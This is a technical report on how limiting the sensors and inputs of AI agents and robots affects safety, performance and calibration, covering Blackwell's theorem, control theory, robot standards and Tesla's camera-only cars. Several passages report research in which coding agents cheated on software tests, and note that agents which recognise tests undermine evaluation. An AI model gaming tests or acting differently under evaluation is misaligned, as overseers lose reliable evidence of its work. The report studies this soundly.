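# Limiting what AI agents and robots can observe: effects on safety, performance and calibration

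## What it means to limit what an agent observes

AI agents and robots act on the information that reaches them. A robot arm works from camera frames and joint readings. A coding agent, a language model that writes software by running commands, works from the files it opens and the output of those commands. This report uses "perceptual bandwidth" as a descriptive label, not an established technical term, for the amount and kind of information about the world that reaches such a system. An observation limit is a deliberate restriction on what the system can perceive or read. Designers impose these limits to protect privacy, to keep out planted instructions, to stop agents from gaming tests, and sometimes only to save money on sensors.

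It is not obvious whether these limits make agents safer, because experiments have had opposite results. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm heated wax in a pan. With only a colour camera, its safety controller lacked information it needed and let the wax overheat in 85% of trials, but this never happened once an infrared camera was added. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), coding agents almost stopped cheating on software tests once they could not read the test files, but their honest work also got worse because they needed the same information that let them cheat.

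### Three kinds of limit

A designer can lower the resolution or frame rate of an agent's input. A delivery robot might receive five low-resolution images a second from a camera that could supply thirty sharp ones. If an agent operates a desktop computer through screenshots, its developer might shrink each image until the small print blurs.

Another way to limit what an agent observes is to remove a modality, or kind of input. The wax-heating robot had a good colour picture, but no increase in sharpness would have let it measure temperature. A web-browsing agent that receives a page's text without its images has also lost a modality.

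World-state access is the ability to read facts about the environment directly instead of inferring them. In a simulator, a robot's control program can read the exact position of every object from the simulator's variables, but on real hardware it has to estimate them from sensors. For a coding agent, world-state access covers files, databases, system logs and sometimes the code that scores its work.

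All of these differ from limits on action, such as a cap on a robot's speed or a rule that a person must approve each payment. Zhong and colleagues tested one of each on the same agents. They hid the test files, which limits observation, and separately made them read-only, which let the agents see the files but not edit them. The two kinds of limit usually overlap, because in general every action both changes the world and yields information. A robot barred from a room cannot see into it either, and a software agent without a network connection can neither send data out nor look anything up. Finding out which restriction made a locked-down agent behave well therefore requires a comparison like that of Zhong and colleagues.

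### Partial observability and belief

The standard model of an agent with an incomplete view is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) took it from operations research and applied it to AI planning in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The model consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability that an action moves the world from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. Instead of seeing the state, the agent receives an observation. An observation function O gives the probability of each possible observation, given the action and the resulting state. An observation limit changes only O and leaves the states, actions, transition function and rewards the same.

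Since it cannot see the state, the agent maintains a belief b, a probability for every state. After it takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The divisor only makes the new probabilities add up to one. A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state, so the agent can forget the rest without losing relevant information.

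Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two closed doors. A tiger waits behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door earns 10, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1. Listening indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief in "left" becomes

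0.85 × 0.5 ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. A second sound from the left raises the belief to about 0.97 and the expected reward of opening to +6.7. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until two more sounds have come from one side than from the other, then open the door on the side with fewer sounds.

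If an observation limit makes listening right only 65% of the time, the agent does best to wait for a lead of five. It also needs more memory because it has to keep a longer count.

### Information and calibration

Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity X reduces uncertainty about another quantity Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y), the entropy, is the uncertainty about Y before X is observed, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after. With two equally likely doors, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A single listen removes 0.39 bits at 85% accuracy and less than 0.07 bits at 65%. The same formula works for real sensors. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour image supplied 22% of the information needed to determine whether the wax was too hot, and the infrared image 80%.

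Calibration is the match between an agent's probabilities and how often the events happen. A perfectly calibrated agent satisfies, for every probability p,

Pr(the event happens | the agent gives it probability p) = p

Low information and bad calibration are separate faults, as the tiger problem shows. The table adds an agent whose hearing accuracy has dropped to 65% but who still computes its beliefs as if it were 85%. The listening rules in the first two rows come from Kaelbling and colleagues; the other figures follow by arithmetic.

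| True accuracy | Accuracy the agent assumes | Lead before opening | Agent's probability that the door is safe | How often it is safe | Average net reward per door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | +4.0 |
| 65% | 65% | 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −10.0 |
| 65% | 85% | 2 | 0.97 | 0.78 | −18.4 |

The agent that knows its hearing is poor stays calibrated but takes longer, listening about fifteen times before it opens a door instead of fewer than three. The agent that does not know this opens the door just as confidently as before and finds the tiger behind it more than one time in five.

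Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of the favourable case in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In their model, a person and an AI assistant each see only part of the world, and the assistant can take actions that reduce what the person sees. The person can still form calibrated, though less certain, beliefs if they know the rules of the situation and either know the assistant's policy or have a calibrated prior over its possible policies. Limiting what an agent observes therefore does not by itself make its beliefs miscalibrated. They become miscalibrated when the agent's model of its own observations is wrong, which is a real possibility if it learned that model from data.

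Clever software cannot make up for a missing observation. If W is the state of the world, X the observation and Z anything computed from X alone, then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X)

The data processing inequality says that processing an observation cannot add information about the thing observed. For example, a neural network that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate fills in digits that are plausible given the photographs it was trained on. That prior knowledge can be very useful, but it isn't evidence about this particular plate.

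*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) qualifies the inequality by pointing out that Shannon's information theory, from which it comes, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The output of a pseudorandom number generator looks like noise to anyone who cannot work backwards to the short program behind it. For an observer with limited computing power, processing can create usable information. A distance map computed from two camera images contains nothing new about the room, yet a small controller may steer well with the map and badly with the images. Withholding a convenient summary while leaving the raw data available therefore limits a weak agent much more than a strong one, which can rebuild the summary.

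### Blackwell's theorem

According to the statistician David Blackwell, a single agent that reasons correctly and pursues the right goal can never do better with less information.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared two sources of observations, which statisticians call experiments. The first is more informative than the second if, for any decision, it lets a decision-maker achieve every result that the second allows. He proved that this holds whenever the second source is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could reproduce its output by adding noise to the first source's output without knowing the state of the world. He proved the converse only for two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the equivalence and dropped an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

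*Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) sets out the easy half of the proof. A decision-maker with the richer source can always imitate one with the poorer source by adding the noise to the good observation and doing whatever they would have done with the noisy version. The theorem depends on this option, which guarantees that the best use of the richer source is no worse than the best use of the poorer one.

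Blurring an image, dropping a sensor and closing a file are all garblings, so the theorem covers all three kinds of limit. But if a designer replaces a radar with a better camera, neither set of observations is a garbling of the other, so the theorem does not rank them.

Suppose a robot must decide whether to drive through a doorway. Going through is worth 20 if the way is clear and −30 if a person is standing there, and waiting is worth 0. These values come from an abstract example in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023). The doorway is equally likely to be clear or occupied, and a sensor reads "clear" or "occupied" with the accuracy shown in the left-hand column. The robot always waits after an "occupied" reading.

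| Sensor accuracy | Expected payoff of going after "clear" | Best choice after "clear" | Expected value overall | Chance of hitting someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor (50%) | −5 | wait | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | −2.5 | wait | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | +2.5 | go | 1.25 | 17.5% |
| 85% | +12.5 | go | 6.25 | 7.5% |
| 100% | +20 | go | 10 | 0 |

Blackwell proved that expected value never falls as the sensor improves. Below 60% accuracy it does not rise either, because the readings cannot change the decision. Collisions, shown in the last column, can increase as the sensor improves. A robot with no sensor never hits anyone because it never moves, while a mediocre sensor makes it just confident enough to go. By collision count alone, the blind robot is safer than the one with 85% accuracy. If the owner prefers the blind robot on reflection, then −30 was the wrong payoff for a collision, and with a large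 enough penalty the robot would wait until its sensor was good enough. A limit that reduces accidents by leaving an agent too unsure to act trades performance for safety, and the owner could have made the same trade by changing the payoffs.

### Where the theorem leaves the question open

Blackwell's result depends on conditions that real agents violate. The agent may learn imperfectly, an adversary may write part of its input, its goal may differ from its owner's, other people may have an interest in what it sees, and its knowledge may change how others have to reason about it. A safety case for an observation limit must rest on at least one of these five problems, because without them the agent could ignore any observation that didn't help. The result also assumes that observing takes no money or computing time, but saving either is not a safety reason for a limit.

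Imperfect learning is the most general of them. Whitmeyer uses the payoffs above to show what happens to an agent that overreacts to information. One reading rules out the good state, and the other should raise its probability from 1/2 to 9/16, which is still below the 3/5 needed to justify going ahead. An agent that raises it to 5/8 instead goes ahead and loses on average, whereas an agent with no information would have stayed put and lost nothing. For any overreacting agent and any size of loss, there is a decision problem in which information causes a loss at least that large.

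Underreaction is less harmful, because an agent that underreacts never does worse with some information than with none. But it can do worse with finer information than with coarser. Whitmeyer considers an agent that moves only halfway from its prior to the correct belief. Its expected payoff is about 4.6 with a three-level reading and 5 with a two-level reading that merges the upper two levels. A correct reasoner would get 5 from both. Whitmeyer proves that Bayes' rule is the only updating rule under which more information never hurts and sometimes helps, within the broad class of rules that distort the correct belief in the same way whatever signal produced it.

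Many deployed policies do not update in this sense; they apply a rule fixed during training. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) worked out exactly when extra information is safe for a fixed rule that acts on a correctly computed belief. Let r(b) be the owner's expected loss when the rule acts on belief b. Better observations spread beliefs out, so an agent that would have stayed at 0.5 might move to 0.15 or 0.85. Extra information never raises the owner's expected loss if and only if r is concave, meaning that the loss at an average of several beliefs is at least the average of the losses at those beliefs. For Blackwell's ideal agent, r is always concave because the agent picks the best action at every belief. It may not be concave for a fixed policy, and then more data can push the policy towards beliefs at which it errs.

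The same condition applies to an agent that reasons perfectly but has different goals from its owner. In the doorway example, the robot might score a collision as −22 while its owner scores it as −30. With no sensor, the robot waits. With the 55% sensor, it goes after a "clear" reading, which gains 1.1 on average by its own scoring but loses 2.5 by the owner's. With the 85% sensor, the two again agree on what to do, and the owner gets the full 6.25. So when goals differ slightly, observations do harm if they are accurate enough to change what the agent does but too inaccurate to make the change worthwhile for its owner. Improving the sensor may then work as well as removing it. This doesn't hold when the goals differ a lot. If an agent is rewarded for passing tests and its owner wants correct code, seeing the tests more clearly doesn't resolve the conflict.

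An adversary breaks a different assumption of Blackwell's setting, that the probability of each observation in each state is fixed in advance. An attacker who can edit a web page or hold up a sign in front of a camera chooses the observation with the agent's likely response in mind. An ideal reasoner with accurate suspicions would discount the doubtful input and lose nothing by having read it. The problem is again imperfect learning, and an attacker makes it worse by looking for errors that chance would rarely trigger. Whitmeyer mentions a related result, by von Beringe and Whitmeyer, that a malevolent party can always exploit agents that overreact to information but never those that underreact.

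The theorem does not account for other people's interests, because in Blackwell's framework information matters only through the actions it leads to. A person whom a household robot films in the bedroom may object to the filming itself, even if it never changes what the robot does. Limiting what the robot observes addresses that objection directly, which no improvement in its reasoning can do.

Finally, the theorem covers a single decision-maker in a world that does not respond to what the decision-maker knows. Two farmers can insure each other against a bad harvest only while neither knows whose crop will fail. If a forecast tells them both, they can no longer make that bargain, and both are worse off. Emmons and colleagues cite a known result that, in games with competing interests, shared knowledge can leave every player worse off. When a person and an assistant have the same goal and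 both play optimally, the favourable result largely holds again, because there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides nothing from the person. It fails if the person makes more mistakes when shown everything, since a helpful assistant may then do better to leave things out. A similar problem arises in testing AI systems, because an examiner who wants to know how an agent behaves in ordinary use learns less from a test that the agent can recognise. Giving the agent a fact that reveals the test can therefore make the examiner's evidence worthless, even if the fact is easy to provide and might help the agent with its task.

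## How much a machine must observe to stay safe

Control theory gives a minimum rate at which a controller must receive information if the machine's errors grow unless they are continually corrected. Two-legged robots and self-balancing scooters are examples, since they fall over if left alone. Below the minimum rate, no controller can keep them upright, however capable it is. Blackwell's theorem ranks one source of observations against another but gives no such minimum.

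### The data-rate theorem

Take a system whose state is a single number x, such as how far the scooter leans. At each step

x′ = ax + u

where x′ is the next value, u is the controller's correction, and a is the factor by which an uncorrected error multiplies. The system is unstable if |a| is greater than 1. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of length L. A message of R bits can tell it which of 2^R equal pieces of that interval contains x. The system's own motion then stretches the piece by |a|. The correction can move the piece back towards zero but cannot shorten it, because it shifts every point by the same amount. After one step the length is

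L′ = |a| × L ÷ 2^R

The interval shrinks only if R is greater than log₂|a|. This is the data-rate theorem, and Nair and Evans, and separately Tatikonda and Mitter, published general versions of it in 2004. A linear system with several state variables may grow without bound in more than one independent direction, each with its own growth factor. The minimum rate is then the sum of the logarithms of those factors (*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, 2019). Directions that settle by themselves need no bits.

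For a = 3, the minimum is about 1.58 bits per step. With one bit per step, the interval grows by a factor of 1.5 each step, and the controller eventually loses control of the system. With two bits, the interval shrinks to 0.75 of its length each step. Eight bits spread over five steps, an average of 1.6 per step, are just enough, because the interval shrinks to 3⁵ ÷ 2⁸, or about 0.95, of its length over those five steps.

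Above the minimum, extra bits improve precision, but with quickly diminishing returns. Suppose gusts of wind add an unknown push with total range w at each step. The length of the interval just before each reading then settles at 4w with two bits per step, 1.6w with three, and w with perfect sensing.

The theorem applies to a weight balanced on a light one-metre rod. When the rod is close to upright, its lean grows as e^(λt), where λ = √(g ÷ length) = √9.81 ≈ 3.13 per second, so the lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds. The controller needs one bit of information for each doubling, which is λ ÷ ln 2, or about 4.5 bits per second. If the rod is a quarter as long, the lean grows at twice the rate and the controller needs about 9 bits per second.

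A greyscale camera with 640 by 480 pixels of 8 bits each and 30 frames a second delivers about 74 million bits per second, some 16 million times what balancing the one-metre rod requires. If the camera points at the ceiling, the rod still falls, because none of those bits concern its lean. A designer could discard nearly all of the camera's data and keep the rod balanced, provided that the remaining data shows promptly which way the rod is falling. The percentage of data that an observation limit removes is a poor guide to its danger, because which bits arrive matters far more than how many. The wax-heating robot, for example, had plenty of colour pixels, but they were nearly useless.

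Real sensors sometimes fail to deliver a usable reading, so no safety margin is wide enough to ensure that an unstable system never crosses it. Sahai and Mitter showed in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that, over a broad class of noisy links, the probability of a large error can at best fall as a power of its size. For example, if each reading fails with probability 0.1 and a = 3, then n failures in a row have probability 0.1ⁿ and let the error grow by a factor of 3ⁿ. An error ten times larger is then about 1/125 as likely, whereas under a bell curve it would be practically impossible. With a less reliable sensor, large errors are more common. If readings fail 30% of the time, an error ten times larger is about 1/12 as likely.

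### Seeing far enough to stop

Many machines have a safe resting state. A parked car, for example, needs no information to stay parked. At minimum, these machines must detect an obstacle far enough ahead to reach the resting state before they reach the obstacle.

In a simple camera model, the height of a person in the image is the focal length, measured in pixels, times the person's real height, divided by the distance. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the detection software needs a person to span at least 40. It will first detect someone 1.7 m tall at

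1,000 × 1.7 ÷ 40 = 42.5 m

A car with a delay t between detection and braking, and a deceleration b, stops from speed v within

vt + v² ÷ 2b

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance reaches 42.5 m at about 71 km/h. The table repeats the calculation for other cases. Halving the resolution halves the focal length in pixels. Cutting the frame rate from 30 to 5 frames per second can lengthen the wait for the next image by up to 0.17 seconds.

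| Camera | Person ahead | Distance at detection | Delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution, 30 frames a second | Adult, 1.7 m | 42.5 m | 0.50 s | 71 km/h |
| Full resolution, 5 frames a second | Adult, 1.7 m | 42.5 m | 0.67 s | 68 km/h |
| Full resolution, 30 frames a second | Child, 1.1 m | 27.5 m | 0.50 s | 55 km/h |
| Half resolution, 30 frames a second | Adult, 1.7 m | 21.3 m | 0.50 s | 48 km/h |
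| Half resolution, 30 frames a second | Child, 1.1 m | 13.8 m | 0.50 s | 37 km/h |

Halving the camera's resolution lowers the safe speed by only a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that keeps to 71 km/h with the half-resolution camera is still doing about 57 km/h when it reaches the adult. Fog also shortens the detection distance, so a car that keeps its speed in poor visibility risks the same crash.

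The way a designer discards pixels matters too. Halving the resolution in both directions removes three quarters of them. Cropping the image to its central quarter removes just as many, but keeps the focal length at 1,000 pixels and the detection distance at 42.5 m. It also narrows the view, so a child stepping off the pavement appears later or not at all. Cropping is probably the better choice on an empty motorway, but could be much worse in a residential street.

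All these figures are upper limits, because they assume that the detector never misses a person who spans 40 pixels and that the person stands still. They support the general rule that a machine can safely sense less only if its speed, or the force with which it can hit someone, is reduced to match.

### Separation distance for robots near people

Standards for industrial robots express this rule as a formula. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) published it in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to *Cobot Safety*, a trade guide, the specification's four modes of collaborative operation are now part of ISO 10218-2, which is in its second edition (ISO, 2025). One mode, speed and separation monitoring, keeps a fast-moving robot away from people. Another, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps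 the robot too slow or too weak to injure anyone.

For the monitoring mode, the specification sets a protective separation distance, which ISO defines as the least distance it permits between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. The distance is a sum of six terms:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, measured most of them for a robot arm that tightened screws on an engine block beside a worker. They compared four neural networks for locating the worker's body in images from a camera that records both colour and depth.

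| Term | Distance it allows for | Figures from Bricher and Müller |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement before the robot has responded | 0.49 to 1.30 m |
| Sr | The robot's movement before it responds | 5 mm |
| Ss | The robot's movement while it brakes to a stop | Left out, because this robot slows down instead |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored space before the sensor registers it | Left out, because the camera's pixels were fine enough |
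| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.15 to 0.40 m in depth |
| Zr | Error in the robot's own position | 7 to 11 mm |

Poorer sensing adds distance by increasing Sh, C and Zd. The intrusion term C depends on the sensor's resolution. For light curtains and similar devices, C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the device reliably detects. A device that detects objects as small as 20 mm adds 48 mm, while one that detects only objects of 40 mm or larger adds 208 mm.

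The largest term here was Sh, the distance a person can cover before the robot slows down. Unless the person's speed is measured, the specification assumes that people approach at 1.6 m/s from more than half a metre away and at 2 m/s from closer. Bricher and Müller's most accurate network, which labels each pixel with a body part, took up to 812 milliseconds from capturing an image to slowing the robot, during which a person can cover 1.30 m. A network that estimates only the positions of the joints took 305 milliseconds, or 0.49 m. The slower network's depth error was 55 mm smaller, but its delay added 811 mm. If the person walks straight towards the camera, the depth error and the distance covered during the delay add up to 1.45 m for the slower network and 0.69 m for the faster one, so observing more detail can increase the distance required if processing it takes longer.

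Bricher and Müller also ran the robot with no sensor for people. They had pressed the arm against a force gauge at five speeds to find out how fast it could move without exceeding the specification's limits for each body part. The resulting speed limits ranged from 50 mm/s for the head and lower legs to 200 mm/s for the thighs, compared with 1,600 mm/s when nobody was near. Without a sensor, the robot had to keep to the lowest speed throughout, so it was no more dangerous than with one, but a work cycle took 35.1 seconds. A conventional laser scanner reduced this to 27.0 seconds, and each of the two networks that locate body parts reduced it to 22.8.

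This feasibility study involved one person and one task. Its error figures are based on averages and standard deviations, which ordinary readings will sometimes exceed. The formula also doesn't account for a person the sensor fails to detect, and the network that draws boxes around whole bodies detected nobody in certain poses. Separate standards for the reliability of safety equipment have to cover that risk. A robot can also slow down when it loses a detection, as this one did when something hid part of the worker's body.

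### Shielding under partial observability

The separation formula accounts for uncertainty by using the worst-case distance to a person. A program called a shield applies the same idea to any set of possible situations. It allows an agent to take an action only if that action is safe in every state that the agent's observations have not ruled out.

Suppose a robot stands in square C2 of the grid below and must move one square each turn. It has a correct map of the pits but relies on a sensor for its own position.

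| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | pit | free | free | free |
| 2 | pit | free | robot | free | pit |
| 3 | free | free | pit | free | free |

A sharp sensor reports the exact square. A coarser one cannot tell column B from column C, and the coarsest reports only the row.

| Sensor reading | Where the robot might be | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Square C2 | C2 | north, west, east |
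| Row 2, column B or C | B2, C2 | east |
| Row 2 | B2, C2, D2 | none |

With the coarser sensor, moving north or west is unsafe because there are pits north and west of B2, and moving south is unsafe because there is a pit south of C2. With the coarsest sensor, moving east is also unsafe because the robot might be in D2, even though the grid and the robot's real position haven't changed. If the robot could stand still, that would then be its only safe action, as with the parked car. If another vehicle were approaching, standing still might not be safe either.

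Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined shields with agents that learn by trial and error. Their shield keeps a list of the states the agent could be in and updates it after each action and observation. It requires a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities, because any chance of disaster, however small, rules an action out. It allows an action only if the agent will still have a safe way to continue, whatever it observes next. A shield that only avoids bad states can still steer an agent into a position where it has to block every action, so Carr and colleagues also required that the agent always be able to reach its goal.

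They tested this on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain starting point and reaching a door while avoiding a faster robot. Without a shield, a standard learning algorithm broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and there were 1,023 violations after training. With the shield, there were none during or after training. When they gradually removed the shield during training, there were 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards, so the agents had largely learned to follow the rules without it.

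Better information helped these agents but could not replace the shield that restricted their actions. When Carr and colleagues let the agents observe the full state, even unshielded agents quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks. Under partial observability, giving an agent the list of states it might be in sped up learning but did not make it safe. In the maze, an unshielded agent that received the shield's list of allowed moves as an extra input still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the plain observation. An imperfect learner may fail to use the information it has, but a shield restricts its actions regardless of what it has learned.

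Gathering information can restore options that weak sensing has removed. In the task with the faster robot, the agent sees only two squares around it but can use a turn to scan the whole grid. At one point the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent scanned, which narrowed down where the other robot might be. An observation limit that disabled the scan would have left the agent with fewer options at that point.

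A shield's safety guarantee can reduce performance. In a task where a rover must not run out of fuel, the shield made it turn back to recharge. Unshielded rovers risked running out and did better when episodes were short, often reaching the goal in under 13 steps. Computing a shield also takes longer as the number of states grows, up to 167 seconds for about 6,000 states in these tests. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) continues this approach by building shields from parts.

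The guarantee also depends on the list of possible states being complete. If the sensor sometimes reports column D from column B and the model leaves this out, the shield will allow moves that end in a pit. But if the model includes every conceivable error, any reading could come from any state, so no reading rules anything out and the shield may have to block every move. In practice, someone has to decide which errors are rare enough to ignore, and safety then depends on whether they judged the frequency of those errors correctly.

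### The best that any controller can do

When no action is safe in every possible state, some risk is unavoidable, and it is useful to know how much. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives an upper bound on how well a robot can perform with a given sensor, whatever software it runs. Earlier bounds of this kind covered particular problems, such as how fast a robot with a given perception delay can fly through unknown surroundings.

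For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the ceiling depends on two quantities. One is q, the best expected reward without any observation. The other is I, the mutual information between the observation and the state. The best achievable reward is at most the largest p for which

p log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)) ≤ I

The left-hand side measures how far a success rate of p departs from the blind rate q, and the sensor must supply at least that many bits. Kaelbling and colleagues' two-door problem is a convenient check. If the choice is scored as right or wrong, q is 0.5. One listen at 85% accuracy supplies 0.39 bits, which limits the success rate to exactly 0.85, and one at 65% limits it to 0.65. An agent that trusts what it hears reaches the limit here, but in harder problems the achievable success rate is usually lower than the limit.

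Majumdar and colleagues applied the bound to a simulated robot that has to get past six randomly placed pillars. The robot takes one reading from a depth sensor, which measures distances along a fan of rays, and then commits to one of ten paths. The reward is 1 for a path without a collision, so the expected reward is the probability of getting through safely. With five rays, the upper bound on that probability was 0.79, while a neural network with fifty rays achieved about 0.86. No controller with the five-ray sensor can therefore be as safe as that network, and at least 21% of its runs will end in a collision. Sensor range also mattered, as a network with a 1.5 m range did better than the upper bound for a 0.9 m range.

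The bound is only an upper limit, so it can show that a sensor is inadequate but not that it is adequate. A designer considering an observation limit can use it as an early test that takes little effort. If the bound is already below the required safety level, more training or a larger network will not help, and the designer has to restore the sensor or change the task. The robot among the pillars, for instance, had no option to stop, and adding one would change the task.

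Changing the task can greatly reduce the need for sensing. In another of Majumdar and colleagues' examples, a robot on a short row of squares must reach a goal without falling into lava, but it does not know where it starts. Moving left once and then right twice brings it to the goal from every possible starting square, so it needs no sensor. A factory that fences off a robot's path uses the same fact, that a fixed plan needs no observations if it works everywhere the robot might be.

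## What happened when cars were given fewer sensors

A self-driving car can't follow a fixed plan on a public road, so it needs its sensors throughout the journey. Most developers combine cameras with radar, which measures distance and speed using radio waves, and many add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla instead removed sensors from models it was selling in the hundreds of thousands. This is the largest real-world trial of removing a type of sensor, but Tesla did not design it as an experiment, and it has no control group.

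### Tesla's switch to cameras

Tesla says it removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. In October 2022 it also began to drop the 12 ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers, which use sound to measure the distance to close objects, mainly for parking. IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022) gives the schedule.

Tesla's cars without radar could do less at first. Tesla capped the speed of Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, at 75 mph until May 2022 (Electrek, 2022). The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stopped listing four safety features for the new cars, including automatic emergency braking. Consumer Reports then withdrew its top endorsement from cars built after 27 April 2021 (Fortune, 2021). Consumer Reports later explained that the Model 3 lost the endorsement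 only temporarily, so Tesla could evidently provide the missing features with cameras.

### When two sensors disagree

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that removing radar made the cars safer. "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," Musk wrote in August 2025, in a post that Electrek (2025) reproduced. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to select which sensor to rely on, and Musk thinks this ambiguity adds risk. Tesla also reasons that people drive using their eyes and that roads are designed for human vision. Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep the radar.

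An ideal driver could not be worse off with radar, by Blackwell's theorem, because the driver could always ignore the radar. Musk's argument must therefore be about software that combines the two sensors badly. That concern is reasonable, but an example shows that a conflict between the sensors can have a clear answer.

Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane on one stretch of road in 1,000. The camera misses it 1% of the time in clear air and 50% of the time in dust, and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of empty stretches. In any weather, the radar misses it 10% of the time and gives a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches. If the two sensors err independently, four possible braking rules have the following rates.

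| When the car brakes | Missed cars, clear air | Missed cars, dust | False alarms, clear air | False alarms, dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera reports a car | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Either sensor reports a car | 0.1% | 5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Both sensors report a car | 10.9% | 55% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| The camera does in clear air, or either sensor does in dust | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

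Braking when either the camera or the radar detects a car prevents most misses but causes eleven times as many false alarms as using the camera alone. Braking only when both detect a car almost eliminates false alarms but causes more misses than using the camera alone. Adding radar can therefore be harmful if the rule for combining the two sensors is badly chosen, as Musk fears.

The last rule is the best of the four if hitting a car is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, because braking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a car exceeds about 1%. When the camera reports a clear road and the radar reports a car, that probability is 0.09% in clear air and 4.3% in dust, by Bayes' rule. So the software should follow the camera in clear air and the radar in dust.

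To apply this rule, the car must detect that it is in dust. If it misclassifies the air as clear, it will ignore the radar and miss half the stationary cars, just as it would with a camera alone. A second sensor helps somewhat, because repeated disagreement between the two is a sign that one has failed, whereas a camera-only car has to detect a poor view from the poor images themselves.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, relies on sensors that fail in different conditions. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), radar detects objects through heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras may be enough to roughly match human drivers. But for a car meant to be much safer than a person, he says weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early",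 in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. The two companies therefore disagree partly about how safe a car has to be.

Musk also wrote that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because their sensors conflicted. According to Waymo (2026), by February 2026 its cars were driving on a growing network of freeways with no one at the wheel, so whatever had delayed them, the extra sensors did not make highway driving impossible.

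### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating whether Teslas detect when their cameras have poor visibility. It opened the investigation in October 2024 over four crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either seeks a recall or closes the case. The analysis, numbered EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

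By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One killed a person and another injured someone. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

When Tesla dropped radar, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA suspects that this software fails to notice poor visibility or to warn the driver in time, and the alleged defect is that failure rather than the lack of radar itself. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

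A late warning matters because the driver is supposed to take over when FSD cannot handle the conditions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. It asked Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether various public statements were accurate, including Musk's post that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

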